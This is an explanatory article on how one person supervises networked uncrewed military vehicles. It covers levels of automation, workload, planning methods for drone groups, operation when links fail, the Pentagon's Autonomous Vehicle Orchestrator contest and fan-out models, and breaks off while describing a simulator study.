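# Human Supervisory Control of Networked Autonomous Systems in Military Operations

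## What is supervisory control, and what does a network change?

In supervisory control, a person, called the supervisor, intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that controls a machine or process. The supervisor sets the goals, watches a display and steps in when something goes wrong. Operators run power stations this way, and pilots fly modern airliners this way for much of a flight. Armed forces apply it to missile batteries and to uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

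In the 1990s, armed forces also began connecting their sensors, vehicles and commanders over shared data networks. The two developments combine when one person oversees many vehicles that exchange data and adjust to each other. Researchers have tried to predict how many vehicles one supervisor can handle (the "fan-out"). They have also tried to explain why supervisors fail to catch a machine's mistakes. One cause is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers have also asked what a commander should find out in an after-action review, the structured discussion that follows a mission.

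When Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in uncrewed systems for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, two or three people still shared work that the US Department of Defense hoped to give to a single supervisor with several vehicles. An earlier attempt to let Predator drone operators handle more than one aircraft at a time had limited success.

### The loop and the supervisor's five jobs

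Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleague William Ferrell drew the idea of supervisory control in the 1960s from the way a manager works with staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to get involved.

Sheridan drew the machine version as a loop with four parts: the person, the computer, the actuators and sensors, and the task. The person sends commands to the computer through a set of controls. The computer drives the actuators (motors, control surfaces, a camera mount), which act on the task. Sensors measure the result, and the computer summarizes it on the person's display.

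A supervisor at a ground station might use four reconnaissance aircraft to search a valley for a convoy. Each aircraft's onboard computer holds height and heading and corrects for wind many times a second. The supervisor only assigns each aircraft a quarter of the valley and looks at the pictures it sends back. Control therefore runs in two loops, a fast one between each onboard computer and its aircraft, and a slow one between the supervisor and the computers. The fast loop keeps running while the supervisor looks elsewhere, and without it one person could not manage all four aircraft.

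*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reserves the strict sense of the term for systems with a fast loop in which the computer responds to new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result, or that condenses data for display. The supervisor may not know which kind they have, because everything they see and do goes through the computer. For example, until there is a storm, an aircraft that can steer around one looks the same on the map as an aircraft that blindly follows a stored route.

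The arrangement in which one person supervises several vehicles came late. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces six stages, starting from hands-on control. In the fifth, designers split the computing between a computer near the person, which helps with planning and detecting failures, and another at the remote site, which does the task. In the sixth, one person supervises several remote processes, each with its own task computer.

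Sheridan described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five jobs. *Planning* means deciding what the computers should do, including which aircraft searches which area and how much fuel to hold back. *Instructing* means turning the plan into commands. *Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation and making small corrections, such as bringing one aircraft down below the cloud. *Intervening* means interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency, for example by recalling an aircraft with an overheating engine. *Learning* means using experience to improve the next plan, perhaps after finding that morning glare off the river hides vehicles on the east bank.

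These jobs feed back into each other at different speeds. A small correction during monitoring shows its effect almost at once. An intervention sends the supervisor back to instructing after a longer delay. What the supervisor learns affects planning later still, often on another mission.

Sheridan and Hennessy add that even in a well-built system, the supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once, because the machines act partly on their own and the whole system is complex. Even with all the facts, the supervisor might not be able to weigh every relevant factor. The display therefore has to select which information to show, and the supervisor depends on that selection.

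### Levels of automation

The loop does not specify how much the computer may do before it involves the person. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this. The table condenses the scale and applies it to a route change for one of the four aircraft.

| Level | What the computer does | A new route for aircraft 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The supervisor works out the route and enters it |
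| 2–4 | Offers all the options, narrows them to a few, or recommends one | The display shows every feasible route, the best three, or the best one |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | The aircraft turns once the supervisor accepts |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft turns after 30 seconds unless the supervisor objects |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or at its own discretion | The supervisor may learn of the turn afterwards |
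| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The aircraft turns, and the supervisor has no say |

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. The US Patriot air defence missile has both modes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left it in management by exception, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

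The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but the supervisor's silence has opposite effects under them. Suppose aircraft 3 proposes its new route while the supervisor is busy with aircraft 1. Under consent, aircraft 3 keeps to its old route and perhaps wastes fuel. Under exception, it takes the new route without anyone having examined the decision. The difference may hardly matter with one aircraft, but with four it matters whenever two of them need attention in the same half-minute.

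Military writers more often speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve before the machine acts, as in management by consent. A person on the loop watches and can override. Here "the loop" means the decision to act, and in both cases our supervisor stays outside the fast control loop. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), fits "on the loop" because operators can override the weapon, but once active it can select and engage targets with no further input. This is looser than level 6, because it doesn't guarantee operators any set time in which to override. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop as a myth.

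### Situation awareness and workload

How well a supervisor can use a veto depends on what they know at that moment and how much else they have to do. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a supervisor reads that aircraft 2 has a quarter of its fuel left, understands that this is too little to finish its search, and foresees a gap in coverage in twenty minutes. It is fairly common for a supervisor with a screen full of accurate numbers to have the first level but lack the third.

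Situation awareness is hard to measure. Experimenters can interrupt a task to question people, but the questions may change how people behave. Self-ratings are easier to collect but, as Cummings and colleagues note, reflect people's judgement more than their awareness.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's mental and physical capacity. Hart and Staveland, whose NASA Task Load Index features in hundreds of studies, defined it as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. So two supervisors can find the same convoy in the same time with very different workloads, and the one near the limit will seem to be coping until another demand arises. Performance tends to be best at a moderate workload and to fall when there is too much or too little to do, and military operations often swing between long quiet periods and short bursts of intense activity.

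Higher levels of automation generally reduce workload in routine operation. If the level is too high, though, supervisors lose skills, lose track of what the machine is doing, and need time to diagnose a failure before they can take over. If it is too low, routine tasks overload them under time pressure and their decisions become less consistent. In an early trial that Cummings and colleagues describe, military personnel matched missiles to missions on two displays. One gave detailed information with light filtering, at about level 2. The other gave a graphical picture and a search algorithm that narrowed the choices, at level 3. The users generally agreed that the first created too much workload, but felt that the second did not show enough detail to understand the problem fully. These results are preliminary and rest on users' opinions, but the trade-off appeared between displays only about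 one level apart.

One way to soften it is to set the level of automation separately for each stage of a task. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers do this for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The aircraft could then sort thousands of images on their own and still wait for consent before leaving their search areas. Later research gives some support to automating the early stages first. The National Academies concluded that people are least likely to lose track of what a system is doing when its AI helps them understand events, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data. Shneiderman (2020) goes further and objects to the scale itself, because on it more automation always means less human control. He would measure the two separately and aim for a high degree of both.

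### What the network promised

The idea of network-centric warfare, also called network-centric operations, developed in the US military in the 1990s. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that would connect sensors, command systems and precision weapons. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularized the term "network-centric warfare" in a 1998 article for the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. A year later, in *Network Centric Warfare*, Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed a fuller theory from case studies of businesses that used information technology to track stock, production and customers.

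In 2001 the Defense Department told Congress that networking would improve military operations through a chain of effects, which AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has also summarised. A well-networked force would share more information, which would improve the information and give everyone a common awareness of the situation. That awareness would speed up command and let units "self-synchronise", meaning that they would coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders. Together these effects would dramatically increase mission effectiveness. Advocates expected forces to act almost continuously, without the usual pauses to gather reports and agree on the next move, and expected decisions to move down to the lowest practical level of command.

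The first link in the chain was the easiest to deliver. According to Lieutenant General Harry Raduege, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, US forces had 100 megabits per second of bandwidth for more than 500,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003 they had over 3,000 for about 350,000 troops, roughly forty times as much per person. The second link, from information to awareness, depends on people, and Cook and Smallman point out that future supervisors will have the same attention and memory as today's.

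A network is also distinct from automation, since a force can share data widely and still leave every decision to a person. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan (2004), in *Human Supervisory Control Issues in Network Centric Warfare*, warn that people often take network-centric principles to require higher levels of automation. The supervisor's job changes most when the vehicles use the shared data to adjust to one another.

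### When the vehicles interact

In the valley example, without a network between the aircraft, each one searches its own quarter, and the supervisor has four separate things to check. With a network, the aircraft exchange data and divide the work among themselves. When aircraft 2 runs low on fuel and heads home, aircraft 3 takes over half of its quarter. Aircraft 1 climbs to relay radio signals from aircraft 3 across a ridge, and from the new height its camera can no longer pick out vehicles on the road. Aircraft 4 carries on as before.

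When the supervisor sees aircraft 3 outside its assigned area, they cannot tell from that aircraft alone whether it is faulty or helping, because the explanation is aircraft 2's fuel state. If the supervisor orders aircraft 3 back, aircraft 1's climb no longer serves a purpose. The supervisor now has to follow the relations between the vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves.

The number of possible pairs among *n* vehicles is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, since each vehicle can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Four aircraft form 6 pairs and 20 form 190, so five times as many vehicles produce almost 32 times as many pairs. The case for networks relies on the same arithmetic. According to Metcalfe's law, which Cummings and colleagues cite, a network's usefulness grows as the square of the number of its users.

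The formula counts pairs of aircraft and does not measure workload. Two aircraft at opposite ends of the valley may not affect each other, and a good planner can keep most pairs that way. The formula also leaves out interactions among more than two aircraft, such as the episode over the valley, which involved three at once.

Cummings and colleagues, drawing on work by Christopher Miller, distinguish three kinds of complexity. Component complexity is the number and variety of parts, here the aircraft. Relational complexity is the number and variety of links between them, and behavioural complexity is the number and variety of things they can do. Adding a fifth aircraft raises component complexity a little. It raises relational complexity by more if it flies close to the others, and it raises behavioural complexity if it behaves in ways they do not. Cummings and colleagues expect behavioural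 complexity to be a particular difficulty with swarms, which are large groups of vehicles that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group.

Rules and displays can reduce the complexity a supervisor has to handle. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a fixed distance apart, which spares them from working out how each flight affects the next as long as there is room. When the airspace fills up, maintaining that distance adds to their workload. Layers of control have a similar drawback. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that activity at one level of a hierarchy tends to be hidden from the others, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the state of the system very hard to work out when conditions are abnormal.

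Cummings and colleagues listed eight problems of supervision that could hold back network-centric forces: information overload, appropriate levels of automation, adaptive automation (automation that changes its level as conditions change), distributed decision-making and team coordination, complexity, decision biases, the allocation of attention, and the supervisory monitoring of operators. Their later chapter added trust and reliability as a ninth problem and accountability as a tenth. They do not rank the problems, and they expect them to overlap and to vary in importance with the mission.

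## How does one person direct many vehicles?

A supervisor with twelve aircraft can command them one at a time, give them a list of tasks, call up a stored group manoeuvre, or set the rules by which they move as a swarm. Even with identical aircraft, these methods differ in how much of the plan the supervisor makes and how much work each additional vehicle adds.

### Four ways of commanding a group

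Most armed forces have so far controlled each vehicle separately. A person chooses each aircraft's destination, route and height, and an autopilot flies the route. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) reports that most US operations at the time needed three people for one aircraft: a mission commander, an air vehicle operator who watched its navigation and health, and a payload operator who worked the camera. Some of them often had little to do. While an aircraft circles over a target, for example, the payload operator moves the camera constantly but the vehicle operator is hardly needed. The Defense Department kept the full crew on every mission partly because it worried about emergencies.

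*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along its route and around no-fly zones, and the outermost handles mission tasks, such as deciding what to photograph. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so the operator has to attend to the inner loops first. Someone who has to fly by hand therefore has little capacity left for the mission. For one person to manage several aircraft, automation has to take over the two inner loops in all of them.

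With a task list, the person decides what needs doing and how urgent it is. For example, they might request photographs of the bridge, the station and the market, with the bridge first. Software decides which aircraft does each task and by what route. The person's workload in giving instructions then grows with the number of tasks, so entering six tasks takes about as long for twelve aircraft as for six. But people tend to send more aircraft because there is more to do, so the time saved may be smaller than it looks.

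A play is a named group manoeuvre with adjustable settings. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who did much to develop this "playbook" approach, borrowed the idea from team sports, in which players rehearse a manoeuvre and then start it on a single word. A "survey" play might have settings for the boundary, number of aircraft, image detail, minimum height and deadline. The supervisor fills in the settings they care about and leaves the rest at their defaults. The software already holds the sequence of steps and assigns each aircraft its tasks, but the supervisor can still set details by hand, such as which aircraft photographs the station.

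Calling a play for twelve aircraft takes about as much effort as calling it for four. But someone has to write and test the plays beforehand, and eventually a situation arises that no play fits. CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was built on "play-based tactics". J.C. Ledé, technical adviser for autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in a DARPA announcement (2019) that users could create new tactics relatively easily between missions.

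In a swarm, the supervisor sets rules that every vehicle follows. For a survey, the rules might be to keep 80 metres from neighbouring vehicles, stay inside the boundary, and head for the nearest street without a recent photograph. Each vehicle works out its own movement from what it senses and what nearby vehicles transmit, so nobody can say in advance which aircraft will photograph the station. Changing a rule takes the same effort for twelve vehicles as for two hundred, but the effects are indirect. If the supervisor widens the spacing to 300 metres to cover the town faster, but the radios reach only 250 metres, the swarm may break into groups that no longer share what they have photographed.

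Plays and swarm rules can overlap. In DARPA's OFFSET swarm trials, for example, commanders called up stored tactics for whole groups. Most drone light shows are not swarms in this sense, because they typically rely on pre-programmed routes and centralised control (DroneDJ, 2026).

| Way of commanding | The person decides | The software decides | Effort of giving orders as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
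| Vehicle by vehicle | Each vehicle's destination, route and timing | How to hold the route | Proportional, or faster if the person also keeps vehicles apart |
| Task list | The tasks and their priorities | Which vehicle does each task, and its route | Proportional to the number of tasks |
| Play | The manoeuvre and its settings | The split into tasks, assignments, routes and timing | Roughly constant |
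| Swarm rules | Spacing, boundary and other rules | Each vehicle's movement from moment to moment | Constant |

A simple formula shows where the differences come from. The supervisor's effort in an hour is roughly

*W* = *a* + *bn* + *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

where *n* is the number of vehicles, *a* is the time spent on the group as a whole, *b* the time each vehicle takes and *c* the time each pair takes. Suppose a supervisor who commands vehicle by vehicle spends four minutes an hour on each aircraft and a quarter of a minute on keeping each pair apart, and nothing on the group. Six aircraft then take about 28 minutes. Twelve take 64.5 minutes, which is more than the hour contains.

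A play moves the work on pairs to the software, so *c* drops to almost nothing, and it makes *b* much smaller. In an invented example, if calling and adjusting the play takes five minutes and each aircraft still needs half a minute, twelve aircraft take 11 minutes and a hundred take 55. *b* doesn't reach zero because aircraft develop faults, and more aircraft develop more of them. Aircraft also send back pictures, and if a person has to look at them all, *b* may hardly fall at all. The "constant" effort in the table covers only giving orders.

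Some early studies fit this pattern. In the research that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, operators handled up to twelve cruise missiles when they intervened only at the level of the mission, and a demonstration found a limit of eight for search munitions given only high-level goals. For attack aircraft on a demanding mission against air defences, the estimate was five. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in their missions and definitions of control. The figure of eight also rested on the assumption that the munitions could coordinate in ways that no system in service then could.

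### From the order to the flight

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air Systems* (2016) describes a prototype display for giving orders to a group of aircraft. A commander circles several aircraft on the screen, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area". The software forms the sub-team, divides the search among its members and gives their old tasks to the remaining aircraft, so an order to a few aircraft can change the work of all the others.

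Suppose the order is "survey this town with twelve aircraft", and the town fills a rectangle four kilometres by three. The software has to turn this order into a measurable *goal*. "Survey" might mean one clear photograph of every street, or a fresh photograph every ten minutes until further notice, which need very different flight patterns. The display should show the boundary, the image detail and the finishing condition before any aircraft takes off. Correcting a misunderstanding takes a few seconds at this point, before later steps build on it.

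The software then *splits the goal into tasks*. The simplest split is twelve squares of one square kilometre each. If the camera covers a strip 100 metres wide, each square needs ten one-kilometre passes, which take an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second a little over eight minutes, plus time for the turns. Some squares may take longer because tall buildings hide the streets between them and may need a second pass. The supervisor can see the squares on the map and redraw them, leave out a hospital, or ask for the station to be covered first.

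*Assignment* pairs aircraft with squares. There are about 479 million ways to pair twelve with twelve (12 × 11 × 10 and so on down to 1). Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all, but it can look wrong to someone watching a single aircraft. Suppose aircraft A is two minutes from the market and three from the station, while aircraft B is three minutes from the market and eight from the station. Sending A to the market, which is closer, leaves B with the eight-minute trip, for a total of ten minutes. Sending A to the station and B to the market takes a total of six. A supervisor who sees A turn away from the market may well think the software has made a mistake. They can override the pairing, and a good display would show that doing so adds four minutes of flying.

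Next the planner draws routes that avoid no-fly zones and leave enough fuel to get home. Where two routes come too close, it resolves the conflict by giving the aircraft different heights or delaying one of them. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and the software checks them all. The supervisor can move a route by hand, but the change may create a conflict elsewhere, so the software has to check the whole plan again.

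Once the aircraft are flying, they send *progress reports*. A map that shades in the streets as the aircraft photograph them is more useful here than twelve moving symbols, because it lets the supervisor compare the result with the goal. The map can still mislead, because a shaded street means only that an aircraft flew over it with the camera running, unless the software also checks the images for blur or smoke. At this stage the supervisor can look at sample images, send an aircraft back, or change the goal.

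Halfway through, aircraft 7 fails near the middle of the town with five strips of its square still to photograph, and the software has to *replan*. If one neighbour takes all five strips, it finishes at least 250 seconds late. If the four aircraft in the adjoining squares share them, one taking two strips and the others one each, the longest delay falls to about 100 seconds plus travel time. But then four aircraft leave their squares instead of one, and the supervisor has more changes to follow. CODE researchers worked on showing the commander the new plan and its possible effects on other objectives. Rules set before the mission determined whether the software carried out the plan at once or waited for approval.

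### One planner or many

This planning can happen in one place or on every aircraft. A central planner is a single computer, usually at the ground station, that collects every aircraft's reports, makes one plan and sends each aircraft its part. In decentralised planning, each aircraft runs planning software, and the aircraft exchange messages to divide up the tasks. One common method is an auction. When aircraft 7 drops out, each neighbour calculates how long it would need to photograph a strip and transmits that time as a bid. The aircraft with the lowest bid takes the strip.

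A central planner can compare whole plans, so it finds the six-minute pairing in the example of the market and the station. A simple auction may miss it. Aircraft A bids lowest for the market, at two minutes, so A goes there and B has to make the long trip to the station. Auctions that run over several rounds with rising prices can find the better pairing, but they require more messages.

Decentralised planning copes better with losses. If the ground station stops transmitting, aircraft that depend on it can continue with their last plan, but nothing reassigns aircraft 7's strips. DARPA refers to "brittle, centralized orchestration" in *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*, a call for research on self-organising groups of AI agents. It also wants researchers to keep these groups predictable by constraining emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from the agents' interactions without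 being directly programmed.

A central planner will normally produce the same plan from the same reports, but the result of an auction is harder to predict because it can depend on which messages get through. Suppose a tall building blocks the radio between aircraft 6 and 8 just as aircraft 7 fails. Aircraft 6 and 8 may each record themselves as the winner of the same strip and both photograph it. Or each may hold an out-of-date message that gives the strip to the other, so neither photographs it.

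In *Communication-as-Control*, Imani and Lan treat such mismatches as a natural result of vehicles sensing different things, and warn that naive ways of communicating do not scale with team size. If each of twelve aircraft sends its status separately to every other, one round takes 132 messages. With a central planner, it takes 24, because each aircraft sends one report and receives one instruction.

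A central planner also makes it easier for a supervisor to find out why a strip moved from aircraft 7 to aircraft 8, because one log holds the reports, the options and their scores. The answer may still be unsatisfying, since "this made the total four minutes shorter" is a reason about the whole team. After an auction, the explanation is spread across several aircraft's logs. Aircraft 8's log shows its winning bid, but it may have won only because aircraft 6, which was closer, never received the offer. To reconstruct this, the supervisor needs accurately timestamped bids from every aircraft involved, and sending those during the mission uses bandwidth.

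Designers can also mix the two. In the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, one leader drone directed three attack drones against three simulated tanks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). A single operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Such a group can operate without the ground station for a while, but it depends on the leader unless another drone can take over.

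*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that its layered planning software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In this design, a person sets the intent and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. Coordination in a simulator does not show whether one person could use that authority effectively over 200 aircraft.

### When the link fails

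Jamming, hills and distance can cut the supervisor off from the vehicles. Before CODE, according to DARPA, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. This made its behaviour predictable, but it could fly on towards a target that had moved.

DARPA's CODE programme was meant to let unmanned aircraft keep working as a team. Under the plan in DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), one person would command six or more aircraft and approve or reject the team actions they recommended. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests held that year at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, which searched for targets behind simulated air defences. The commander supervised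 them at first. When communications degraded or failed, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and continued to divide the work among themselves, including attacks on unexpected targets. In a final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones, again without communications or GPS for part of the time.

The tests are good evidence that the aircraft could keep coordinating by themselves, but they provide much less evidence about supervision. Although DARPA called the demonstrations successful, its announcements include no count of missed or wrongly chosen targets and no measure of how well the commander understood the situation once contact returned. The aircraft in the final demonstration also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to receive the software.

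A broken link also changes the effect of each level of automation. An aircraft under management by consent can only wait for approval. Under management by exception, no veto can reach the aircraft, so the supervisor has in effect approved all its actions in advance. The supervisor therefore makes the real decision before launch, by setting limits on where the aircraft may operate, for how long, and what it may do.

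For the town survey, the area might be the town plus a corridor for the flight home, and the time limit 40 minutes. The aircraft might have permission to take photographs, relay messages and take over a lost neighbour's strips, but not to descend below 100 metres or follow a vehicle out of town. Each limit prevents a different problem. Without the time limit, for example, the aircraft could still be surveying at low level when friendly helicopters arrive an hour later.

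DARPA's accounts of CODE mention "pre-set mission rules" and established rules of engagement but do not specify limits of this kind. The Pentagon's more specific directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in Scharre (2023), requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator, which leaves stopping as the only option when the link is down.

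Michael Carey proposes a more detailed scheme in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the map into cells, each with a risk classification, a ceiling on autonomy and an expiry time. In an empty stretch of enemy ground, a suitably certified aircraft could attack a defined class of target by itself. Around a hospital, the ceiling would be much lower. The aircraft would carry the map, so it could change mode as it crossed a boundary without a message from the supervisor.

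The aircraft does need to know where it is, and without GPS its position estimate drifts. Carey would therefore not certify an aircraft for autonomous operation in any cell where its position error could exceed the cell's tolerance. Carey concedes that the real work is getting the classifications right and keeping them right as the battle moves. This seems to me the weak point of any authority set in advance, because people may enter a cell that was empty at launch and the supervisor cannot send the aircraft a correction.

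Limits rule out some actions but don't help an aircraft choose among the rest. A 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes giving machines a version of "commander's intent". In the US Army, this is a statement of the required end state and key tasks that lets subordinates carry on when the plan breaks down or they lose contact with headquarters. Software would turn the statement into machine-readable tasks.

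Links also come back, sometimes only for a few seconds. Burak Oktenli, also writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that an aircraft's permissions should shrink at once when its link or sensors degrade, and return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator has given fresh input. Otherwise an enemy could toggle the permissions by switching a jammer on and off. An enemy who knows this rule might jam all the time. Oktenli would therefore let the aircraft keep doing useful work while its permissions are reduced, such as navigating, tracking a target and relaying data. That reduces the loss, but a commander counting on the attack would still have to do without it.

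### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is now seeking a single product, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that can take plain-language orders, direct mixed groups of vehicles and work over unreliable links. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for adopting commercial technology, launched the project in January 2026 as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In its launch notice, DIU (2026) describes software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, wants people to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities in ordinary language instead of clicking through menus. This would be close to play-calling, but the commander would not have to learn a set of predefined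 plays.

DIU's guidance for companies includes sample orders, according to Breaking Defense. One puts craft 1 to 5 into a diagonal formation, which leaves little to interpret. Another has vehicles hold their position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to determine what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses. If the software chooses a response without alerting the supervisor, the supervisor may find out only when the vehicles move.

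The guidance also requires the software to work with intermittent contact and to give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". A short demonstration may not test this well, because a symbol on a map can look the same whether it shows a live position or an estimate from ten minutes ago.

According to DroneDJ, the contest runs in five phases, from software alone to live demonstrations, and companies that fail a stage drop out. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies. OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. A mistranslated command could still do damage, because the rest of the system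 would pursue the wrong goal.

On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, the evaluation focused on software that lets operators task, manage and understand different kinds of vehicles, and the department will publish the results when the challenge ends. Officials say the software reduces operators' workload, but they have not yet released figures for how many vehicles one person commanded, how often the software misread an order, or how often the operator noticed the error.

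## How do models predict how many vehicles one person can supervise?

The formula for a supervisor's hourly effort used the time each vehicle needs as a known input. Fan-out models estimate that time from the behaviour of a single vehicle. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise while each still performs acceptably.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention from its supervisor. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring the vehicle back to acceptable performance, including the time to find out what is wrong, decide what to do and enter the command.

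Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the help takes 15 seconds. The whole cycle lasts 75 seconds. The supervisor is free for 60 of them, which is enough time to help four more drones, so one person can supervise five. In general,

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed this formula in 2003 for ground robots. The fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times, so it rises from five to nine whether better autonomy doubles the neglect time or a better display halves the interaction time.

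*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes vehicles never need help at the same time, the supervisor is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and the supervisor always chooses the right vehicle to help. With five drones, each request would have to arrive just as the supervisor finished with the previous drone. Five is therefore an upper limit, and a real supervisor would probably manage fewer.

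### Olsen and Wood's activity time

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, and that they often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. Users also sometimes watched a robot while it moved, so the robot was active but not neglected.

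Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

*FO* = *AT*/*IT*

The two measures are related by *AT* = *O* × *IT* + *NT*, where *O* is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. If the drone keeps searching while the supervisor helps it, *O* is 1, the activity time is 75 seconds and the fan-out is again five. If it stops working during the interaction, *O* is 0, the activity time is 60 seconds and the fan-out is four. The fan-out is lower in the second case because Olsen and Wood count only active robots, and one of the five is always idle while the supervisor deals with it.

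The researchers couldn't time interactions directly because users do most of the work in their heads. Instead, they gave each of eight people 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measured the average number moving. They divided the activity time by this number to estimate the interaction time, which they called "interaction effort". If the formula was right, robots with the same controls should give the same estimate, however intelligent the robots were.

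| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round what it can sense | 5.11 | 2.88 |

The differences in effort were not statistically significant, which supports the formula. But the estimates came from the formula itself, so this result only checks consistency.

In another experiment, Olsen and Wood slowed down the bouncing robots. Fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, but interaction effort also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. Their explanation is that a person with more robots spends longer checking them all and remembering what each one was doing. An interaction time measured with two vehicles may therefore be too short for ten, in which case the formula will overestimate fan-out.

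### Adding the waiting times

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the supervisor. A vehicle may wait in a queue (WTQ) while the supervisor deals with another one. It may also wait because the supervisor has lost situation awareness (WTSA) and hasn't noticed or understood that it needs help. Their formulas are

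*WT* = Σ*WTQ* + Σ*WTSA*

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

The first sum covers every queue, and the second covers every wait caused by lost awareness. *IT* already includes the time a vehicle waits while the supervisor works on its problem.

Suppose the drone from the first example waits 5 seconds in a queue and another 20 because the supervisor hasn't noticed its request. The fan-out falls from 5 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, although the drone and its controls haven't changed.

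Adding the waits to the interaction time is a cautious choice, because a drone takes up none of the supervisor's time while it waits for the supervisor to finish with another. Waiting lengthens the drone's cycle from 75 to 100 seconds, but the supervisor still spends only 15 of them on it. The formula in effect counts the time that the drone spends below the acceptable standard as time the supervisor spends on it. This makes sense for an aircraft flying towards a missile battery, but it is too strict for a ground robot that can safely stand still.

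Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulator. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person flew one half-hour session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Each person used one of four displays: a table, a timeline, a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes, or a timeline with management by exception, in which the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

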